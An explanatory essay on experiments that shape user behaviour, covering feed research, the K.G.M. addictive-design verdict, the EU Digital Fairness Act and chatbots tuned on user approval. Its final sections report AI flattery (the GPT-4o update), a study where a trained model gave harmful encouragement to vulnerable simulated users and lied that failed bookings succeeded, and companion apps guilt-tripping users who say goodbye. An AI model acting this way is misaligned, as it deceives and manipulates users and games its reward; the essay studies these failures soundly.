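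Asking for consent limits how many people an experiment can include. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as Facebook's, 0.02 standard deviations, an experiment needs about 80,000 people, and few research teams could persuade that many to install an extension. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes only about 800. So a company that wants to measure tiny effects has a reason not to ask for consent, although a smaller study can find the effects that matter much to an individual user.

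Volunteers might also behave differently because they know that someone has altered their feed. In *Outer Limits*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a related worry on Reddit. Their extension replaced the text, images and comments of real posts, and they warned some of the 219 participants that this might have happened. The warning made no significant difference to whether people thought the posts looked altered. The researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

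That is encouraging, but the test was rough. It could rule out only differences of half a standard deviation or more, 25 times the size of Facebook's effect, and it measured whether posts looked genuine, not how they made people feel. Still, it puts the burden of proof on researchers who say that a warning would ruin their experiment, since they could test this in a small trial.

Volunteers also can't consent for the people they interact with. A volunteer whose feed contains more hostile posts may write angrier replies to people who never agreed to take part. In a comparison of methods, Mao and colleagues note that participants' actions in a reordered feed have real effects on the platform. Their own extension avoids this by intercepting votes and comments before they reach Reddit. However, participants who believe that their intercepted comments were posted are being misled, so protecting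 bystanders this way means deceiving the volunteers a little more.

### What outsiders still can't test

A browser extension changes X's website but not its phone app, so a volunteer who uses both gets less of the treatment than the researchers intended. People who will install a stranger's software may also differ from those who won't. An extension changes only a few feeds at a time, while X's ranking weights affect everyone's at once and influence what people write. If hostile posts stopped getting attention anywhere on X, their authors might stop writing them, and an experiment on scattered volunteers can't detect that effect.

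Condom-Tibau and colleagues argue that researchers can do more on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and run working feeds. Some researchers have already tested alternative feeds there during major political events. Users can choose such a feed knowingly, which makes consent easier to arrange. But people who pick an experimental feed on a small network may not react as X's users would, and researchers still can't access X's ranking through Bluesky.

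The ranking has also changed since it was studied. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the company now recommends rage-baiting posts less often, by an order of magnitude. In October 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced changes meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. By December, Mick had found code that labels posts that push people to reply and stops counting predicted replies to them, but couldn't confirm that X had switched it on.

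If X has done that, it has begun to separate replies that people are glad to have written from replies that a post baited them into writing. Outsiders can't tell from the published code how well this works. The social scientist Gregor Wiedemann argues in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that X's newer code is less transparent than it seems, because a large model called Grok now controls the selection. To check Bier's figure, outsiders will have to recruit volunteers and collect their feeds again.

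## Addictive design in a Los Angeles court and in EU proposals

Outside researchers can see what a social network shows people, but have to guess what the company knew about the effects. Lawsuits can reveal more, because a court can make a company hand over internal documents and lawyers can question its executives under oath. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury reached the first American verdict on addictive design, meaning features said to cause compulsive or excessive use. The jurors found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court papers as K.G.M. That autumn the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two laws that would regulate such features directly.

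### Blaming the features and not the posts

K.G.M. said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram at a young age because of their attention-grabbing design, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She said the addiction led to depression and anxiety. She also sued TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's owner, but both settled before the trial.

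The features at issue included infinite scroll, push notifications and algorithmic amplification, according to EPIC's *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever someone nears the bottom of the page, so there is no last page at which to stop. Notifications prompt people to return after they have left. Amplification works by ranking posts, and the ranking can favour whatever keeps a user engaged. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people overuse an app when something carries them past the point where they would have considered stopping. Infinite scroll seems to do this whatever the posts are about.

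Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects web companies from liability for what their users post, so a complaint about particular videos would probably have failed. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued instead that the companies' own design had harmed her. Meta and Google replied that the claim was barred by both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects publishers who carry lawful speech. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected these arguments several times, most recently in a June 2026 ruling. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes the finding that Meta's features caused harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared."

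Infinite scroll can be separated from content, even though people wouldn't scroll for hours without posts to see. It works the same way whether the posts are recipes or quarrels, and a company could remove it without taking down any posts. The argument that design is separate from content is weaker for ranking, because a ranking algorithm does nothing except choose content. Deciding which of 500 posts someone sees first is much closer to what a newspaper editor does, so an appeal court could accept the argument for infinite scroll and reject it for amplification.

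### What the companies knew, and what they had to pay

The jury heard from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and from Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram. EPIC reads the evidence as showing that the companies knew these designs harmed users, especially children, and used them anyway to boost usage. EPIC campaigns against such practices, so its summary is hardly neutral, but Kuhl also thought that the evidence could support such a finding. A press release from the plaintiff's side, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes the ruling as finding substantial evidence that Meta showed "a willful and conscious disregard" for young users' safety. Kuhl also found substantial evidence suggesting that YouTube put its profits ahead of that safety. "Substantial evidence" means that reasonable jurors could have reached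 the conclusion, whether or not the judge would have.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation for K.G.M.'s injuries, with Meta responsible for 70% of it, or $2.1 million, and Google for the other $0.9 million. It added punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, of $2.1 million against Meta and $0.9 million against Google. In total, Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million.

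That sum is small for either company, but K.G.M.'s lawsuit was a bellwether, a case that a court tries early to show what similar cases are worth. California courts have combined more than 3,000 of these lawsuits into a single proceeding. If every plaintiff won $6 million, the total would be over $18 billion.

### The defence on causation

Meta's main public reply was that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports. Google objected that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In Bansal (2026), *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska calls causation one of the companies' decent defences, because it is very hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific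 feature caused her harm.

To prove that a design feature harmed her, a plaintiff has to show that it made her use the service more and that the extra use made her ill. The company's own A/B tests could help show the first, because they can measure how much longer people stay when a feature is on. The second is harder to show, since Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved people's mood only slightly on average.

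Averages also don't settle what happened to one person. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 light users become depressed, and 260 of every 1,000 heavy users who are otherwise just like them. Heavy use then accounts for 60 of the 260 cases, or

60 / 260 ≈ 23%

Jurors in an individual case hear about the plaintiff's own history. If they knew only that the plaintiff was depressed and used the app heavily, they would have to conclude that the depression would probably have occurred without it. The law also didn't require K.G.M. to show that Instagram was the only cause, and Kuhl found the evidence sufficient for its features to count as "a substantial factor". A complex illness can have several substantial factors, so Meta's statement could be true and the verdict still correct.

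### One verdict and many settlements

On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that YouTube also challenged the verdict. Meta's appeal was still pending in early November. The separation of design from content will presumably be central to the appeal, since Meta says the plaintiffs' theory improperly gets around Section 230.

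No second jury has tested the theory in the Los Angeles proceeding. The plaintiff in a trial planned for July settled with three companies and dropped her case against Meta. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for habits they say began with YouTube at the age of three. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with them just before and during jury selection, and Snap followed on 2 November. The first school district chosen for trial also settled. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, complained to Bansal that bellwether cases are supposed to be a statistical sample, and that parties who opt out leave everyone without the data. Settlements aren't admissions of liability, and Dickinson thinks companies are settling even cases they might win, to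 avoid the risk of a massive verdict. Massachusetts's case against Meta is set for trial in May 2027 before a judge without a jury, according to Law360's *Meta Set For 2027 Trial In Mass. Social Media Addiction Case*.

In the largest settlement, reached in August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state a total of up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. About $5 billion of that depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar obligations. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists changes for teenagers that include limits on night-time use, hidden like counts and the option of a chronological feed. The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, one of the features at issue in K.G.M.'s trial. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports that some observers worried instead that the settlement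 went too far, because the states had won concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or a court had imposed them.

New Mexico's two awards against Meta in 2026 are poor evidence about addictive design. In March a jury awarded $375 million over Meta's failure to protect young users from predators. In October a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech.

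### Negligent is not the same as manipulative

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. Manipulation is different. A landlord who leaves a staircase unlit can be negligent without influencing anyone's choices, and someone can manipulate a friend into a decision that does the friend no harm. The K.G.M. jury had to decide whether the companies were careless in designing and running their services, whether they should have warned young users, and whether K.G.M. was harmed as a result. It didn't have to decide whether infinite scroll bypasses people's judgement.

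The punitive damages come closer to a verdict on manipulation. California allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and K.G.M.'s trial lawyers at The Lanier Law Firm say in *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict* that the jury found all three. Fraud would mean that the companies deceived people. But the ruling defends the award against Meta by citing the company's conscious disregard for young users' safety, which concerns the risk Meta was willing to take more than how its features influenced anyone.

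If the jury was right, though, Meta and Google can no longer defend themselves by saying that nobody meant any harm. The failure to warn also matters, because people find it easier to resist an influence they know about. But a teenager who has read a warning may find it no easier to put the phone down, so concealment can't be the only thing wrong with the design.

The verdict concerned one person who started using the platforms at a young age. It doesn't establish that autoplay or infinite scroll is unlawful, and an adult with the same complaint might well lose.

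### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act (DFA) on 11 November 2026. The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses treat consumers, and add a chapter on digital services. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the act entered into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) goes through the text article by article.

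Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or to "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". The word "otherwise" suggests that deception and manipulation are only two of the ways to distort behaviour, so an authority could act against a design without first deciding what counts as manipulation.

A proposed EU blacklist would ban some dark patterns, meaning designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, in all circumstances. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reports that a draft leaked two days before publication listed ten. One is a false claim that a product has almost sold out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). The Commission could add to the list itself by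 "delegated act", without Parliament and the Council having to pass a new law each time.

For social networks and chatbots, a change to a definition may matter more than the list. Consumer law asks whether a practice makes people take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken, a term that seems to require a purchase. Article 3(3) would count continuing to use a service as such a decision. The legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say this would write into law an interpretation that had already emerged under the old directive. The change would remove any doubt that the law covers free apps that take only people's time.

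A/B tests measure this kind of decision. In the worked example at the start, for every 250 users, the new version brought back one who would not otherwise have returned. A regulator who obtained the test logs would have better evidence of a changed decision than most consumer cases offer. But the standard in the existing directive is normally a practice's effect on the average consumer, and a change that brings back one person in 250 hardly affects the average one. If the new act keeps that standard, a regulator may have to challenge the whole interface that hundreds of small tests have produced. The regulator would also have to show that the change distorted people's choices, since users come back to better services too.

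The directive protects consumers who are especially vulnerable to influence because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) would add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgement. That might cover a man whose wife died last month, but probably not someone who tends to feel lonely at eleven at night, although a company can time its notifications for that hour. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment was a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal forbids advertising based on profiling only when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as health data.

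The act would define addictive features and give people the right to switch them off. It also has a rule on AI that simulates relationships, so the Commission evidently thinks the problem extends beyond feeds. For the most widespread infringements, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €6 billion, over a thousand times what K.G.M. won.

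### Is addictive design a sound category?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objects that the addiction in question is not a recognised diagnosis and that the proposal's definition of addictive features is circular. The first point is largely correct, since psychiatrists' standard manuals list gambling disorder but not social media addiction. But lawmakers don't need a diagnosis to regulate a product. Regulators can limit noise at night without proving that it causes an illness, and K.G.M.'s injuries included depression and anxiety, which are recognised diagnoses.

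A circular definition would be a more serious fault. If a law defined a feature as addictive when it leads to compulsive use, and heavy use were the only sign of compulsive use, every popular feature would count as addictive, including a good search function. A regulator needs a way to recognise compulsive use that doesn't rely on the amount of use.

Based on the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a regulator could ask whether people, on reflection, wanted to spend the extra time. It could have a company turn autoplay off for a random group of volunteers, then ask them a month later whether they want it back. If they have watched less and are glad of it, the feature was keeping them watching against their considered wishes. If they are eager to turn it back on, it was probably just convenient. The answers would be imperfect, since people don't always know what is good for them, but they would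 not be circular. They might also show that autoplay is a problem on one service and harmless on another, in which case a fixed list of addictive features would be too crude.

The Commission's own estimate of the benefits depends on the same distinction, because an evening spent watching videos is lost time only if the viewer would rather have done something else. Its impact assessment estimates that the whole package could prevent harm worth €13.7 billion a year, or roughly €30 per person in the EU, and this figure includes the value of lost time.

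European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, thinks the proposal asks too little of companies. In Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, one of its policy advisers welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the act still leaves too much to users. Stanciuc (2026), *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the plan includes an off switch for addictive features, but this helps only users who find it and use it at a sensible moment. They are better placed to make that decision when planning the next day than when they are already forty videos in. EDRi had already asked for fairness "by design and by default" in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (EDRi, 2026). Critics of Meta's settlement with the states made a similar complaint about its reliance on parental controls.

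Defenders of an off switch can answer that it lets adults decide for themselves, and that many people like autoplay. This is a good argument against a ban but a weak one against changing the default. If the feature started switched off, people who like it could turn it on with the same single tap, and those who never open the settings would be protected. Companies would lose engagement, but a large loss would suggest that few users cared enough about the feature to turn it on.

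Sibony and colleagues approve of much of the proposal but question its scope. They call the title a misnomer because the act would cover unfair practices in ordinary shops as well as online. They also want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, not only its digital part. Even the narrower power could conflict with the EU treaties, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, because the treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and outright bans may be essential. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that EU law already deals with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

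### What existing law covers

The companies have a point, because two EU laws already prohibit manipulation in some form. The table compares the main provisions.

| Provision | Status | Whom it protects | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Users of online platforms | Interfaces that deceive, manipulate or otherwise impair free and informed decisions |
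| AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Anyone an AI system affects | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm |
| KIDS Act | Proposed September 2026 | Children | Addictive design, among other things |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed November 2026 | Consumers | Interfaces likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort economic behaviour |

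Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) is worded much like Article 10 of the new proposal, but it covers much less. It applies only to online platforms, which host and spread material from their users, so it does not cover an ordinary web shop or a game. It also excludes the many practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data protection law already covers. Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface.

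The AI Act's ban applies to any service that uses AI, including a feed ranked by machine learning, even if the company did not intend to distort people's behaviour. But it covers only techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that are at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It would probably not cover a feed that takes twenty minutes a day from millions of people, because the harm to each is small, but it might cover a companion app that talked a distressed teenager out of seeking help.

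Neither law in force mentions addictive design in its binding provisions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term appears in the operative text of EU legislation for the first time in the KIDS Act and the DFA. The two proposals are meant to work together, and the DFA leaves age checks to the KIDS Act.

### Do these laws reach the test, or only the design?

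All the provisions in the table concern what a service does to its users. Article 25, Article 5 and Article 10 apply whether or not a company was running an experiment, and they don't require it to obtain consent, consult an ethics board or debrief anyone.

They can still make an experiment illegal, because real people use each version being tested. A company that may not show everyone a false "almost sold out" notice may not show it to 1% of users for a week, either. This is the A/B argument in reverse, and it gives a clear answer on OkCupid, because a false 90% match score is likely to deceive however few people see it. Facebook's emotion experiment would be much harder to prove illegal, because the company told users nothing untrue and it would be difficult to show that filtering posts by their emotional words changed anyone's decision to keep using the site.

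If both arms of a test are lawful, the company can run it without telling anybody and learn how to hold people's attention longer. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive patterns follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a company that tests thousands of variations for time spent will keep finding patterns that are not yet on any list. The Commission's power to extend the blacklist would only partly solve this, because each extension would come after a company had already found the pattern.

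The DFA does address one predictable use of testing. A company required to offer an off switch for autoplay could test twenty positions and labels for it, and keep the version that the fewest people used. Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules. The test results would be evidence against the company, since they would show that it had rejected versions that more people used.

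Other parts of the DSA deal more directly with testing. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess certain risks, including risks to users' mental well-being, before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Regulators can require these companies to explain how they test their algorithms, but officials usually ask after a test has happened, and the people in it still don't learn about it. Oversight under Meta's American settlement is similarly limited. An independent auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, but only to check whether Meta is keeping its promises, and the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

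American liability law affects testing indirectly, because plaintiffs can use the results as evidence. An internal experiment that found a feature made teenagers feel worse would help a plaintiff prove that the company knew. The company could respond by fixing the feature, or by no longer measuring how teenagers feel. Negligence law discourages deliberate ignorance to some extent, because a company can also be liable for risks that a careful company would have discovered, but that is usually harder to prove than what the company wrote down.

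The EU already requires consent for some product tests. Under Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act, a company that wants to test certain "high-risk" AI systems in real-world conditions before selling them must submit a plan to a regulator and generally obtain informed consent from the people involved, who may withdraw at any time. These systems include software used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. The rule doesn't cover social media feeds, so a social network can test a new ranking on millions of teenagers without asking them.

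## Chatbots tuned on user approval: the GPT-4o update and companion apps

Chatbot companies also test new versions on users who don't know about it. A social network chooses among posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer can train it to produce whatever users respond to best. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

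### How thumbs-up ratings change a chatbot

The update changed GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. To build a version of the chatbot, OpenAI takes a model that can already produce text, trains it on examples of ideal responses, and then improves it by reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, software scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", which cover whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

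For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that adding this signal, along with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

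Suppose a user asks whether she should put her savings into a friend's restaurant. A frank answer scores 0.9 out of 1 on the company's own standards and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a gushing answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Which one wins depends on how much approval counts towards the total:

- If approval counts for 20%, the frank answer scores 0.82 and the gushing one 0.66.
- If approval counts for 50%, the frank answer scores 0.70 and the gushing one 0.75.

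With these numbers, the gushing answer scores higher when user approval counts for more than about 43%. Above that weight, training makes the model gush more, even though nobody told it to flatter users.

User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before April. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), ChatGPT asked users to choose between competing responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

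### A good test result and some uneasy testers

Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran it through sets of test questions, checked it for safety and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. It did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. None of the formal evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI launched the update despite the staff's doubts because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

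*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful, and that one, which staff called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that in that test people liked HH's answers better and more of them returned each day.

The two accounts differ on what the staff knew. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI not only lacked a way to measure the problem but also launched the update after some of its staff had identified it by name.

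OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists worse cases, including one in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in maths, science and coding.

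Users liked HH in the test but complained about it after the launch, possibly because people in the test saw only their own conversations. Someone whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant may be pleased, but once people post their conversations, others can see that it calls their plans brilliant too. Many users may also have gone on liking the update, since the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users.

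### How a test can find flattery that nobody designed

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to make the chatbot flatter users. It did so because some candidate versions flattered people more than others, and the company kept the one that people liked and came back to. Philosophers disagree about whether unintended influence can be manipulation, but the effect on the user is the same whether or not it counts as manipulation.

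The episode also complicates a proposed remedy for engagement-based ranking, which is to go by what users say they want instead of what they click on. A thumbs-up is one way of saying what you want, but it is closer to an impulse than to a reflective preference, because people give it right after reading an answer and often don't know enough about the subject to tell whether the answer is good.

Meta has published figures on how much training on user approval can change a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of the heart emoji that users can attach to responses from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward signal alongside helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot, and each version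 answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures come from separate automated scoring.

| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Only about one response in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% rise means 128 hearts per 100,000 responses instead of 100. To get those 28 extra hearts, Meta had to make the chatbot more cheerful for everyone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

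Training on user approval can reinforce behaviour that no company would choose to increase engagement, such as the chatbot's new habit of saying "bye". People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training therefore produced a chatbot that kept saying goodbye, in one example in reply to a greeting. This was easy to spot, and Han and colleagues treated it as a fault. A chatbot that agrees slightly too readily is much harder to catch, because each agreeable answer looks reasonable by itself.

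### Training on simulated users

Five months before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user approval could lead to behaviour much worse than flattery. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the answers with especially good or bad ratings.

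Within a few rounds the model was behaving harmfully. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these simulated users rewarded support. In another setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if they heard about it, so the trained model claimed the booking had gone through.

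Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model identified them from what they wrote about themselves and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version of this experiment, the text describing these users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result did not rely on such hints.

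If real chatbots did this, ordinary testing could easily miss it. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Staff who test a chatbot by talking to it might never see the behaviour, since few of them would come across as gullible. The model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity hardly changed.

Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in the booking one, where the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead discouraged users from making one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

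The experiments had no human users, so they don't establish how often people would reward such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble. The GPT-4o update and Meta's trial have since supported part of their argument. Both suggest that training on real users' approval can make a chatbot more flattering or less helpful, though neither company's account shows a chatbot singling out vulnerable people. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for chatbots that serve users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable failure of this kind of training.

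*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had become delusional, and found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. Because the study looked at people for whom things had gone wrong, we can't infer from its figures how often chatbots flatter other users, or whether training on approval was the cause.

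### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This helps only if the company has a better measure of satisfaction than whether users return each day, since HH had done well on that measure.

OpenAI's longer account makes more useful promises. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some models before launch, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason not to release it, even if the A/B test looked good. Volunteers know they are testing a model, so inviting them is also a small step towards consent. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. The promise to block launches is especially hard for outsiders to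 check, because they don't see the versions that a company rejects.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI then estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A change in ChatGPT's tone could affect all of these people, though the figures are not evidence that it caused anyone's symptoms.

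OpenAI still faced commercial pressure, and some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also began to let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". This respects people's wishes more than secretly choosing for them, although constant agreement may do the most harm to those who enjoy it most.

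In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at 100,000 people. Some protested that no other model had made them feel loved. Their attachment doesn't prove that the model manipulated them, because people also become attached to things that are good for them. An adult who knows about the flattery and still wants GPT-4o has a much better claim to be making a considered choice than someone who liked HH without knowing about the flattery or the test.

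### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. They earn most of their money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. Some have openly tuned their chatbots to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a 30-day A/B test on Chai, in which the company selected replies by predicting whether the user would continue the conversation and not ask for a different reply. By the end, the share of new users still using the app was 30% higher than in the group without these predictions.

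*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. People often say goodbye instead of just closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share sometimes exceeded half in long conversations. The app can use a farewell to recognise that the user is about to leave and respond before they go.

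The researchers audited six popular apps, testing 200 goodbyes on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list. Two people checked the companion's reply to each goodbye for emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
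| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app the researchers included for contrast. With Flourish, it is 31%. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth implied that the companion would suffer, as in "I exist solely for you". Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

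De Freitas and colleagues suggest that Flourish differs from the others because of what the apps are designed for. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, but an audit of replies can't show why the others didn't. Chai, which had tuned its chatbot for retention two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Some of these may be clingy because their creators wrote them that way, though the company still profits if they keep someone talking.

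The researchers tested whether these replies work by having 1,161 people talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied Jessie's answer, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you… I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 |
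| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
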